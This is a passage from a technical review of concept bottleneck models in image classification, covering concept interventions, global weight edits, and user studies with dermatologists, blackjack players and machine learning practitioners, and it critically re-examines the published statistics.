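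| Concept list | Source of corrections | None | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts in the rule | Always right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Concepts in the rule | Right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Concepts in the rule | Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| Incomplete | Always right | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
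| Incomplete | Right 80% of the time | 77.6% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| Labelled by CLIP | Always right | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| Labelled by CLIP | Right 80% of the time | 71.9% | 57.6% | 53.2% | 52.3% |

With the right concepts and perfect answers, one correction per robot made the model more accurate than the ordinary network. With the fallible expert, whose answers were right 80% of the time, one correction barely achieved this, and further corrections made the model worse. This is probably because the model already recognises most body parts more reliably than the expert does. It can only guess whether a robot has knees, so the expert's answers help there, but on the other parts they add more errors than they remove.

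The language model was also right about 80% of the time on average, but it recovered only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with 42% for the simulated expert. Its mistakes were concentrated on knees, where it too was guessing. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the two sources' answers about knees, their results swapped as well. A corrector's usefulness therefore depends less on its average accuracy than on whether it is right where the model it corrects is wrong.

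No correction could make up for a concept missing from the list. About 40% of the test robots had feet of a shape not seen in training, and the incomplete list had no unit for that shape. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model was right on only 77% of these robots and on 92% of the others. Three other designs, which predict the label from extra image information as well as the named concepts, did not beat the ordinary network with this list either.

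When CLIP had labelled the concepts, accurate corrections sharply reduced the models' accuracy. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each model's own predicted concept values to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though no concept answer had changed. The models had been relying on leakage, the extra information in the exact predicted values, which any yes-or-no correction removes.

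One of their experiments combines a global edit with local ones. They required the weight on "has knees" to be zero or more, a rule a practitioner might choose because both types of robot can have knees. The true weight is negative, so the fitted weight became zero. Accuracy without corrections rose because the model no longer used a concept it couldn't detect. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without the constraint, and the corrected model was less accurate than the unconstrained one. Removing a badly detected concept helps when nobody corrects the model, but it also prevents users from making the most useful correction.

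Checking concepts also takes time. In a second benchmark, a model judges whether completed Sudoku boards are valid by predicting 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. It passes uncertain boards to a person, who verifies some of the concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues measured the work saved as the share of boards the model labels, minus the average share of concepts a person has to check. With blurry images and a target of 99% accuracy, a standard concept model saved 58.8% of the work without any checking and 66.6% when people verified up to three concepts on each uncertain board. Verifying all 27 also saved 66.6%, because the extra checking offset the gain from the model labelling many more boards.

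### Dermatologists and blackjack players

Programs made all of these corrections. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) describe the two experiments in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* as the first in which people worked on a task with a concept bottleneck model and could intervene on it.

The first experiment had 12 participants, all doctors, consultants or trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each looked at 10 photographs and decided whether the patient had a malignant melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. As a second opinion, they saw the diagnosis of a model trained on 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". On its test set the model was 91.2% accurate on concepts and 88.5% accurate on the diagnosis, but it was right on only 70% of the study's photographs. Every participant could see the concept values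 and change them with sliders, which immediately updated the model's diagnosis. One of the two groups also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a concept's value.

In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack. They played the first game alone and the other 14 with a model that suggested moves. The concepts described the hands, for example the total of the player's cards, and the correct move was the one a standard strategy guide recommended. Furby and colleagues used two models. The accurate one was right on 99.8% of concepts and 98.9% of moves. They weakened the other by training it on images with differently designed aces and sevens, and it was right on 96.4% of concepts and 81.3% of moves. For each model, one group saw only the suggested move, a second also saw concept values, a third had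 sliders as well, and a fourth had sliders and saliency maps.

Many participants never used the sliders. Seven of the 12 dermatology participants used them, making 93 changes on about 32 of the 120 readings. Of the 52 blackjack players who had sliders, 23 used them, making 243 changes on about 60 moves over the whole experiment. Simulated tests don't capture this because an oracle always supplies an answer.

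People used the sliders to explore how the model reacts as well as to correct errors. Furby and colleagues counted a change as an error correction if the participant moved a concept once, to a value close to 0 or 1. They counted everything else as exploration, such as moving a slider back and forth or leaving it in the middle. By this measure, 45 of the 93 changes in the dermatology study and 160 of the 243 in the blackjack study were exploration. Only 14 changes altered the model's diagnosis, and only 29 altered its suggested move. Participants made fewer changes as they went on, perhaps because they had learned how the model behaved or because the novelty had worn off. But when the blackjack models got concepts wrong, players kept making about two changes per move.

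The changes generally made the concept values more accurate in the skin model and the weaker blackjack model, but the models' final answers did not improve to match. In the dermatology study, the model was mostly no more accurate after people changed its concepts than before. The accurate blackjack model got worse, and only the weaker one matched or beat its starting accuracy. The accurate model had almost nothing to correct, so most changes to it could only be exploration or mistakes.

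Furby and colleagues conclude that the models weigh concepts differently from people, which is plausible because correcting a concept's value does not correct the weight a model gives it. Leakage could also produce this pattern. They trained the skin model's second stage to minimise diagnostic errors. If that stage came to depend on exact concept values, moving a slider all the way to 0 or 1 would have destroyed useful information, as it did in the robot experiments. Both explanations fit their data.

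### Agreement, trust and accuracy

Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often a person's answer matched the model's. On readings where the dermatology participants left the sliders alone, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the photographs. When they used the sliders, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and Furby and colleagues take it as a sign that people who don't intervene trust the model too much. But participants chose when to use the sliders, and they probably did so when they already doubted the diagnosis. If so, agreement would be lower in those cases even if the sliders had no effect on trust.

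In the blackjack study, the relationship was reversed. Agreement was 86.7% on moves where players used the sliders and 77.1% on moves where they did not (p = 0.041). Part of this difference comes from the measure, which counts a match with any suggestion displayed before the player moved, so each new suggestion adds another chance to match. Agreement with the model's first suggestion was nearly the same, at 76.7% with the sliders and 77.1% without. Some players may also have moved the sliders until the model suggested the move they already wanted to make.

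In discussing agreement, Furby and colleagues at one point give the models' concept accuracies as if they were accuracies on moves. This makes players look far too sceptical of the weaker model. Players agreed with it 74.6% of the time, which is 22 points below its concept accuracy but only 7 points below its 81.3% accuracy on moves.

The more important measure is whether people made better decisions. Dermatology participants who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not (p = 0.46). Those with saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for those without (p = 0.09). No group worked without the model, so the study cannot show whether the model helped the doctors.

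For blackjack, Furby and colleagues report these accuracies, averaged over participants:

| What players had | Accurate model | Weaker model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Concept values as well | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders and saliency maps, not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Sliders and saliency maps, used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

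Seeing concept values improved players' accuracy (p = 0.042). Players who used the sliders were not significantly more accurate than players who had no sliders (p = 0.27) or players who had sliders but left them alone (p = 0.195). Players who could see the accurate model's concepts but not change them had the highest accuracy in the table, but they still did worse than the model alone, which was right on 98.9% of moves in its own test. With the weaker model, players who used the sliders did slightly better than the model's 81.3%.

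Furby and colleagues see a risk here too that people will trust the model too much, because using the sliders raised agreement with both models but raised accuracy only with the weaker one. They suggest that people who don't know a subject well follow the model when they are unsure, whereas the dermatologists used the model only as a second opinion.

These numbers are weak evidence. Groups averaged 13 players, and the groups that used sliders were even smaller and self-selected. Furby and colleagues report ten p-values, mostly from one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in one direction only. Five are below 0.05, all between 0.03 and 0.042. A standard correction for ten comparisons would require a value below 0.005, and none is that low. The studies are best read as finding no benefit to decisions from changing concept values, but they were too small to rule one out.

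Furby and colleagues describe a related 2024 experiment with a similar result, in which Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues asked people to label images with a model's help. Some participants received fixed predictions, while others could choose which parts of the image the model should focus on. The first group was right 73.57% of the time and the second 72.68%, so this control made little difference. Participants often agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong. Because the second group chose image regions rather than correcting named concepts, the experiment is only indirect evidence about local interventions.

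### Making one correction go further

If people make few corrections, it would help to reuse each one. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024) add a memory to the model. When someone corrects a mistake, the memory stores the new concept values together with the image's encoding, the list of numbers that feeds the last layer of the concept detector. For each new image, the system finds the stored mistake with the closest encoding. If the distance is below a threshold, the system applies the stored correction. Otherwise, the model predicts as usual. The threshold is the largest distance at which reusing corrections doesn't lower overall accuracy.

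Oikarinen and colleagues' model misidentified a strainer as a hat. With such a memory, this error would need correcting only once, provided that later strainers had similar encodings. But if a bonnet's encoding also fell within the threshold, the memory would wrongly apply the "not a hat" correction to the bonnet.

Steinmann and colleagues simulated the corrections and compared the memory with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the same corrected examples. They stored corrections for a test set of bird photographs, then tested the model on blurred, recoloured or otherwise altered copies. Accuracy rose from 64.8% to 69.1% with the memory and to 74.7% with fine-tuning. On the images for which the memory found a match, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7%. This is an easy test of reuse because every altered photograph has its original in the test set.

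Two experiments on handwritten digits tested whether corrections carried over to new images. The model recognised the digit as a concept and then classified it as odd or even. When the training data contained very few nines, the memory raised accuracy from 91.2% to 94.0%, while fine-tuning raised it to 91.8%. When the training digits had misleading colours, the memory raised accuracy from 68.6% to 74.9%, while fine-tuning raised it to 88.1%. But the memory needs no further training, and a user can inspect it and delete a bad correction.

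It can also direct people's attention to new images that resemble past mistakes. On ordinary bird photographs, it found the model's errors about as well as the usual method of flagging low-confidence predictions (AUC 0.848 versus 0.837). It did clearly better when a coloured patch had identified each species in the training images but was absent from the test images (0.851 versus 0.774). That is useful because a model that relies on a spurious cue is often confidently wrong.

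The memory is still not a global edit, because it doesn't change the second stage of the model and stores only mistakes in which enough of the concept values were wrong. If the model recognises every concept correctly but still labels a picture of a dog on a bed as "table", there is no correction to store, and the model will repeat the error on the next similar picture.

Stochastic concept bottleneck models, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues introduced in 2024, spread a correction across concepts instead of across images. An ordinary concept model treats each value separately, so a user who corrects "fur" must correct "snout" as well. A stochastic model estimates how the concepts vary together. It describes their values for an image, before conversion to probabilities, by a mean μ for each concept and a covariance Σ for each pair. If a user sets concept j to c'_j, the expected value of every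 other concept k becomes

μ_k + (Σ_kj / Σ_jj) × (c'_j − μ_j)

Suppose "fur" has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with "snout". Raising "fur" by 2 then automatically raises "snout" by 1.2. A post-hoc version from 2025 adds these covariances to an already trained concept bottleneck model.

A correction that spreads to related concepts still affects only one image and leaves the weights from concepts to labels unchanged. The spread can even reinforce a spurious link, because the covariances come from training data. If nearly every table in training stood next to a dog, a user who tells the model that an object has a flat top may also raise the model's value for "dog", and a faulty weight on "dog" will then affect the prediction more.

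Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, make corrections possible in an ordinary network that has no concept layer. They first train a probe, a small model that reads concept values from the network's internal representation z, using a modest set of images with concept labels. When a user supplies new concept values c', they search for a representation z' that stays close to z but from which the probe reads c'. The search minimises

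λ × (mismatch between the probe's reading of z' and c') + (distance between z and z')

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on matching the user's values. The rest of the network then computes a label from z'. For a single concept and a linear probe with direction u of length 1, the closest exact match is z' = z + (c' − u·z)u, which moves the representation along the concept's direction until the reading is right.

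If the network has learned to ignore that direction, the correction changes nothing. Laguna and colleagues therefore measure how much corrections reduce the prediction error on average, and fine-tune the network to increase that reduction. On chest X-rays, networks tuned this way benefited more from corrections than concept bottleneck models did. Like a global edit, the fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour on every input, but it requires labelled data and further training. It also makes the network respond more strongly to concepts in general, and doesn't let the user reduce the influence of a particular concept.

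## Global edits made by researchers who know the faulty concept

A global edit can help less than expected because the edit doesn't work or because the person making it chose the wrong concept. Researchers can test the edit alone by building a known fault into the training data and then deleting the concept responsible.

### Ten shifts in MetaShift

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested such edits on ten pairs of training and test sets from MetaShift. For each pair, they trained a post-hoc model to distinguish five classes, such as airplane, bed, car, cow and keyboard. One of these, the shifted class, appeared with different things in training and testing. In one pair, every training picture of a bed contained a dog and every test picture of a bed contained a cat. They set the weight of "dog" for "bed" to zero, and in a second version also rescaled the remaining weights. For comparison, they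 fine-tuned the model on images from the target domain.

Average accuracy was 65.6% before the edit, 68.6% after pruning, 75.0% after pruning and rescaling, and 85.9% after fine-tuning. The rescaled edit therefore achieved almost half the gain of fine-tuning without using any images. The averages hide a wide spread:

| Shifted class | Appears in training with | Appears in testing with | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled | Fine-tuned |
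| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bed | dog | cat | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 92.0% |
| Bed | cat | dog | 68.0% | 70.0% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Table | dog | cat | 52.0% | 54.0% | 62.0% | 76.0% |
| Table | cat | dog | 66.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 76.0% |
| Table | books | dog | 60.0% | 58.0% | 78.0% | 72.0% |
| Table | books | cat | 62.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Car | dog | cat | 71.8% | 71.8% | 74.4% | 94.9% |
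| Car | cat | dog | 62.0% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Cow | dog | cat | 77.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Keyboard | dog | cat | 62.0% | 58.0% | 72.0% | 94.0% |

Pruning alone raised accuracy in five cases, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in three. Pruning with rescaling raised it in eight and lowered it in none. When the training images of tables included books and the test images included dogs, the edited model was more accurate than the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuned accuracy isn't an upper limit here, probably because the fine-tuned model had few images to learn from.

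These percentages represent small numbers of images. In eight rows, the figures change in steps of 2%, which is consistent with 50 test images of a single class. The other two rows are consistent with 39 cars and 36 cows. An average over all five classes would change in much smaller steps, so the figures almost certainly cover only the shifted class. On this count, pruning produced a net gain of ten correct images out of 475, seven of them from one case, cars trained with cats.

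The paper's average gain for pruning also looks too high. The paper gives 2.9 points, but the rows above average 67.7%, a gain of 1.9. The other five average gains it reports for this experiment match its case-by-case results, so 2.9 is probably an error. If so, the rescaled edits gained nearly five times as much as pruning alone, not three times.

Most of the improvement therefore came from rescaling, which enlarges the other weights and can favour the edited class whether or not the deleted concept caused the errors. For tables trained with books and tested with dogs, pruning "books" left one fewer image classified correctly, and rescaling then added ten. For keyboards, pruning "dog" left two fewer, and rescaling added seven.

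The choice of test images may explain the harm. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe a shift from tables with dogs to tables without them, but every test set contained either cats or dogs. The directions for "dog" and "cat" are probably similar, so a keyboard next to a cat may get a positive value for "dog". Deleting "dog" would then remove evidence that happened to favour the right answer. Pruning might have worked better on images of keyboards with no animal nearby.

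Rescaling may only restore the balance between classes that pruning upset. The experiment can't settle this because it includes neither the accuracy on the other four classes nor a test of rescaling without pruning, such as enlarging all of the "table" class's weights, including the one on "dog", by the same factor.

The experiment would also be hard to repeat exactly. The main text describes the underlying network as a ResNet50 variant, but the appendix describes it as the smaller ResNet18. One appendix lists 50 training images per class and a weight penalty of 0.002, while another lists 100 images and a penalty of 0.05. A stronger penalty concentrates the weight on fewer concepts, which would make each deletion matter more. The ten cases also overlap, since four are about tables.

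The hybrid model, with its residual path, gained 1.7 points from pruning and 5.8 from pruning with rescaling, compared with 9.3 for the plain model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had predicted a smaller gain for the hybrid, but the test sets are so small that the difference only weakly supports their prediction. The hybrid's accuracy rose from 40% to 56% on keyboards but didn't change on cows.

### Deleting backgrounds from a bird classifier

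A test on Waterbirds avoids the problem with rescaling, because it only deletes concepts and measures the effect on both classes. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao and colleagues (2024) built the concept layer in an unusual order, finding the concepts before naming them.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of CLIP's image encoder for a large collection of captioned web images. This network rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned set of 8,192. Each direction belongs to one unit, whose value measures how much of that direction an image contains. They named each unit by comparing its direction with CLIP's text vectors for 20,000 common English words and choosing the closest word. A linear layer then predicted the label from the unit values.

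The version of Waterbirds they used has no counterexamples. Every training landbird is over land and every training waterbird is over water. After fitting the linear layer, they kept only the five largest weights for each class. For "landbird", these were on units named "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic". For "waterbird", they were on "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". The researchers sorted the ten by name into bird concepts and others, and deleted one set or the other:

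| Model | All test images | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 82.8% | 98.6% | 71.3% | 93.3% | 57.5% |
| Only bird concepts kept | 89.4% | 96.8% | 86.6% | 91.4% | 71.3% |
| Bird concepts deleted | 60.8% | 95.0% | 28.5% | 85.8% | 28.8% |

Keeping only the bird concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 13.8 points and lowered accuracy on the combinations seen in training by less than two points. Accuracy improved for both kinds of bird on the unfamiliar background, as expected if the model stopped using the background. An edit that only favoured one class would have helped one kind of bird and hurt the other. The edit used no images from the target domain and no further training. I give this result more weight than the MetaShift result as evidence that a global edit can work.

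The edit didn't remove the background's influence completely. Waterbirds were still 20 points harder to recognise over land than over water, compared with 36 points before. One possible reason is that CLIP itself has learned to associate objects with their usual backgrounds, so a unit named "gull" may respond partly to the sea. Rao and colleagues warn of this, giving the example of a unit named "plane" that responds to an airport terminal.

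The last row of the table suggests that the other concepts were also impure, and that units with names like "forest" and "beach" still carried some information about the bird. If these concepts responded only to the background, the model would classify landbirds over water as waterbirds as often as it does waterbirds over water, 85.8% of the time. It would then be right on 14.2% of landbirds over water, but it was right on 28.5%. For waterbirds over land, the same reasoning gives 5.0%, but the model was right on 28.8%.

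### Whether the names are right

The researchers who edited the bird classifier relied entirely on the units' names. To check such names, Rao and colleagues asked 22 people to look at the images that most strongly activated a unit and rate, from 1 to 5, whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the name described it. The survey covered 15 units from the autoencoder and, for comparison, nine of CLIP's own output units, which another method had named. The autoencoder's units generally scored higher on both questions. But ratings were lower for units whose directions matched their names less closely, and for some of the poorly matched units, the images shared no common concept.

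Other units responded to a clear concept but had the wrong name, often because the vocabulary lacked a better word. Two units named "bridges" responded to different kinds of bridge, and were renamed "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" once the researchers added those terms. When the researchers instead removed the word for bridges, the names became "prague" and "lisbon". A user who saw "prague" among the reasons for a label might well delete the unit as irrelevant, without realizing that it detects bridges.

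A comparison with human annotations of scenes also gave modest results. Of the attributes that either the model or the annotators assigned to an image, both assigned 18.3% when the model used the autoencoder's units, and 22.0% when CLIP directly scored how well each attribute matched the image.

Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025) confirmed the core ideas in their reproduction, *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, but got weaker results than the original. Many active units did not match their assigned names well, so the model's explanations could not be trusted without checking. Some of the gap in results may come from the data, because, according to their code page, only about 68% of the links to the original training images still worked as of February 2025.

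To fix this, they trained the autoencoder further with an added reward for moving each unit's direction towards the text vector of its name. This raised the average cosine similarity between the two to about 0.54, where 1 means they point the same way. In a user study, people found the resulting concepts significantly more interpretable. The model lost a little accuracy. They could push the similarity close to 1, but a much weaker push worked best in their experiments.

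*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) goes further and uses an autoencoder's units only to propose concepts. It then has images annotated for those concepts and trains a separate layer to predict them. It doesn't use the units themselves as the concept layer, on the grounds that a unit's name is a hypothesis that is often hard to validate.

Models that take their concept values directly from CLIP have a similar problem. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that CLIP's scores align poorly with the concepts they represent, especially fine-grained ones.

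None of this need show up in a model's accuracy. In Schmalwasser and colleagues' tests with random directions, models with learned concepts did only slightly better than random models with equally long concept lists, because the last layer can undo the mixing. Suppose the network's representation has two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and two random "concepts" are

c₁ = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ and c₂ = 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₂

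Then 0.6c₁ + 0.8c₂ equals a₁. If a₁ predicts the label, the last layer can recover a₁ with the weights 0.6 and 0.8, and the concept model is as accurate as the original network. In general, when the representations fill only m dimensions of their space, m random directions are enough to recover them, even if the space is much larger.

Now suppose someone has labelled c₁ "dog" and c₂ "flat top". A user sees a weight of 0.6 on "dog" for the class "table" and deletes it. The score becomes 0.8c₂ = 0.64a₁ − 0.48a₂. Regardless of what the network learned about dogs, this edit makes the model rely less on the useful quantity a₁ and start using a₂, which it previously ignored.

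Real concept directions are rarely this bad, so in practice it matters how far off they are. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured this on synthetic pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, where they knew every concept's true value. They first fitted the last layer to the data as usual, then replaced it with the correct rule for getting from concepts to the 36 classes. The replacement is in effect the most thorough global edit possible, made by someone who knows exactly how the concepts define the classes.

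| Where the concept directions came from | Concept values right | Accuracy with fitted last layer | Accuracy with the correct rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures from the task itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Visually different pictures of the same concepts | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% of them flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3, another vision model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
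| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Every model was nearly perfect with its fitted last layer, but with the correct rule instead, the model that had learned its concepts from visually different pictures fell to 21%, and the one that used the object detector was barely better than guessing. Random mistakes in the labels did almost no damage because they cancelled out in training. The detector's mistakes were systematic, and it often missed concepts that were present. These results are probably worse than they would be on photographs, since simple shapes on a white background are unlike the images such vision models learn from. But they show that an edit can be correct in terms of the concepts and still break an accurate model.

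Post-hoc models with borrowed concept images, like those in the MetaShift experiment, can have the problem in the second row. An editor can at least check for it by training a classifier to tell the concept images from the task images, as Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest. They used the classifier's error rate ε to compute the score 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it never errs. Across pairs of image sets, this score correlated above 0.9 with how much the concept detectors' accuracy changed between the two sets. The check needs task images but no concept labels for them.

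### Passing a correction back to the original network

All of these edits change a concept model but not the network underneath. In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) object that such edits cannot correct biases in the network itself and depend heavily on what people already know. Their method automatically looks for harmful concepts, removes them from a temporary concept model, and then trains the original network to imitate the edited model.

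The method runs the network on a labelled validation set and picks the classes that the network most often confuses with each other. For those classes only, it fits a linear concept model that reproduces the network's scores. The concepts are phrases written by a language model, and CLIP scores them against the image regions that matter for the network's predictions. The method then adds up, over the validation images, how much each concept lowered the score of the true class or raised the score of a wrongly predicted one. It sets the weights of the worst concepts to zero.

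To pass the correction back to the network, the method combines the edited model's predictions for the confused classes with the original network's predictions for all the others. It then trains the network for ten more epochs (passes through the validation images) to match these combined predictions. In one example, the network had mistaken a sword lily for a bougainvillea. After the method removed the concept "prominent spadix in the center of the flower", the network relied less on the flower's centre and got the label right.

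The method requires no concept annotations, but it needs much more data than pruning does. It uses the validation images at every stage, and it needs their class labels to find the confused classes and to decide which concepts did harm. It also retrains the whole network.

Accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of network and dataset that Xiong and colleagues tried, by between 0.17 and 2.64 points. In six of the combinations, they also removed concepts at random and ran the rest of the procedure unchanged. This raised accuracy by an average of 0.30 points over the unedited network, compared with 0.72 when they removed the chosen concepts. Choosing the concepts well therefore helped, but about two-fifths of the improvement occurred without it, perhaps because the network benefited from further training on new images. It would be useful to know how the method compares with ordinary fine-tuning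 on the same labelled images.

The corrected errors suggest the same thing. On flower photographs, the method corrected 144 test errors across three networks, and 52 of them involved none of the classes whose concepts it had edited. The gains were fairly stable as long as the method edited fewer than a quarter of the classes, but they shrank considerably when it edited all of them.

Xiong and colleagues also asked 30 paid volunteers to judge the removed concepts, and on average the volunteers rated them about equally as cues for the true class and for the wrong one. The researchers take this as a sign that the method targets features that mislead people too. But a concept that also points to the true class isn't clearly faulty, and deleting it removes some useful evidence. This kind of fault also differs from the example of a dog next to a table, because the confusing features belong to the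 flowers themselves. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiments don't show whether the method would help a network in a new domain.

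## The first user study of global editing and its attempted replication

In the experiments so far, researchers knew which concept to delete because they had planted the fault themselves. Someone editing a real model has to find the fault first. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which volunteers chose what to delete without knowing how the training images differed from the test images.

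### Thirty volunteers and nine faulty models

They trained models on nine sets of MetaShift photographs. Each model distinguished five classes, and one of these, the shifted class, always appeared with the same extra thing in training. In one set, every training picture of a keyboard also contained a cat, but no test picture of a keyboard did. This time they built the models on CLIP and took the concepts for all five classes from ConceptNet.

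Thirty machine learning practitioners and researchers volunteered, and each edited all nine models. Participants saw the names of the five classes and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the shifted class, then selected which concepts to delete. They were told to "remove concepts from the model that might hinder generalization", with the suggestion that concepts unrelated to the class might be good candidates. They saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine models.

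On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts per model and took 34 seconds to do it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared these edits with three alternatives. Random pruning deleted the same number of concepts, drawn by chance from the same ten. Greedy pruning also deleted that number, but at each step it removed whichever concept raised accuracy most. Fine-tuning again served as an oracle, and greedy pruning is one too, because it needs labelled images from the target domain. Average accuracy on the shifted class was:

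| Model | Unedited | Random pruning | Users | Greedy pruning | Fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept layer only | 62.0% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| Hybrid, with a residual path | 64.2% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 86.7% |

(The paper prints 85.6% for the fine-tuned hybrid, but its nine separate results average 86.7%, which also matches the gain it reports.)

The users' gain of 9.9 points is about half the gain from fine-tuning and four-fifths of the gain from greedy pruning. All 30 volunteers raised the average over the nine models, and 26 improved at least six of them, but only eight improved all nine. The other 22 each made at least one edit that didn't help, and they couldn't tell which without accuracy figures.

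The hybrid gained 9.4 points, almost as much as the plain model. This is a little surprising, because the hybrid gained much less than the plain model when the researchers themselves deleted the known concept and rescaled the rest. Both experiments used small test sets, so it's hard to say how much a residual path limits global edits.

### Keyboards and paintings

The averages again hide large differences between cases. These are the results for the plain model:

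| Shifted class | Appears in training with | Unedited | Users | Greedy pruning | Fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bed | dog | 72.0% | 83.0% | 83.2% | 90.0% |
| Keyboard | cat | 52.0% | 78.7% | 79.9% | 98.0% |
| Bed | cat | 70.0% | 81.3% | 80.4% | 82.0% |
| Couch | cat | 68.0% | 75.1% | 88.2% | 92.0% |
| Painting | lamp | 58.0% | 60.7% | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| Pillow | clock | 74.0% | 81.1% | 79.9% | 72.0% |
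| Television | fireplace | 42.0% | 45.9% | 48.3% | 88.0% |
| Fork | tomato | 60.0% | 64.2% | 68.5% | 96.0% |
| Car | snow | 62.0% | 77.7% | 73.7% | 72.0% |

Keyboards improved by 26.7 points, but paintings by only 2.7. Random pruning lowered keyboard accuracy to 41.2%, so the choice of concepts clearly mattered for keyboards. The gap between the two was wider in the hybrid, where keyboards rose from 52.0% to 78.8% and paintings stayed at 64.0%.

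The concept lists may explain this. The keyboard model also had to recognise birds, so its list probably contained animal words, some of which would respond to a cat. The painting model's other classes were buses, cats, computers and snowboards. Few words for these would respond to a lamp, so the volunteers may have had no word to delete that represented the real fault. Greedy pruning, which could check every deletion against accuracy, gained only 5.5 points on paintings. The four cases involving a cat or dog improved by an average of 14.0 points, compared with 6.7 for the other five, although cars in snow did better than most of the animal cases.

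The test sets had 50 images per class, so a gain of 9.9 points means about five more correct images per model. Thirty people made 270 edits in total, but they all edited the same nine models, and the researchers tested them on the same images. The sample for judging whether global edits work in general is therefore closer to nine than to 270. The average gain was positive in all nine models, with a standard error of 2.5 points across them, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

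### What happened to the other four classes

For the user study, unlike the controlled experiment, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also report accuracy over all five classes, which shows whether the edits harmed the other four. Averaged over the nine plain models, it rose from 80.3% to 82.2% after the users' edits.

Each class has the same number of test images, so these figures also give the accuracy on the four classes that nobody edited. That accuracy was about 85% before and after editing, and it changed by at most about half a percentage point in any of the nine models. The users therefore improved accuracy on the shifted class with almost no loss on the others.

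Fine-tuning did much worse by this measure. It raised accuracy on the shifted class by 20.4 points but lowered it on the other four by about 5.5, which left accuracy over all five classes at 79.9%, slightly below that of the unedited models. The worst case was the model that had seen beds only with cats, whose overall accuracy fell from 80.4% to 66.8%. For paintings and pillows, fine-tuning lowered accuracy even on the shifted class.

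The paper's summary that users achieved half of fine-tuning's gain is true only for the shifted class. Over all five classes, the users' edits did better than fine-tuning on average, so fine-tuning is not the upper limit that the word "oracle" suggests. This probably has more to do with how the researchers fine-tuned than with fine-tuning in general, since a training set that kept all five classes in balance should avoid most of the damage. Greedy pruning isn't an upper limit either, since users beat it on three of the nine models. This is possible because choosing the best single deletion at each step can miss a better combination.

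### Whether the users' edits were rescaled

Most of the improvement in the controlled experiment came from rescaling, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the volunteers' edits only as pruning and never say whether the remaining weights were rescaled. Their code doesn't settle the question either, because the instructions published with it cover how to learn concepts and train models, but not how to edit them.

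The results suggest that they did rescale. Without rescaling, pruning a positive weight can raise a class's score only where the concept's value is negative. If all the values are positive, pruning can never change a wrong answer to the shifted class, so accuracy on that class cannot rise. CLIP's values are nearly always positive. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the values average 15 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match, and only 5% are below 11. The user study used a smaller version of CLIP, which probably behaves similarly. In that study, even random pruning raised accuracy on the shifted class in four of the nine plain models. Without rescaling, that would require many negative values. Subtracting each concept's average could have produced them, but the researchers describe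 no such step.

A small example shows what rescaling adds. Suppose "keyboard" has a weight of 1 on "keys" and 1 on "whiskers", and consider a picture of a keyboard without a cat and a picture of a bird:

| Picture | Value of "keys" | Value of "whiskers" | Score before | "Whiskers" pruned | Pruned and rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyboard without a cat | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
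| Bird | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

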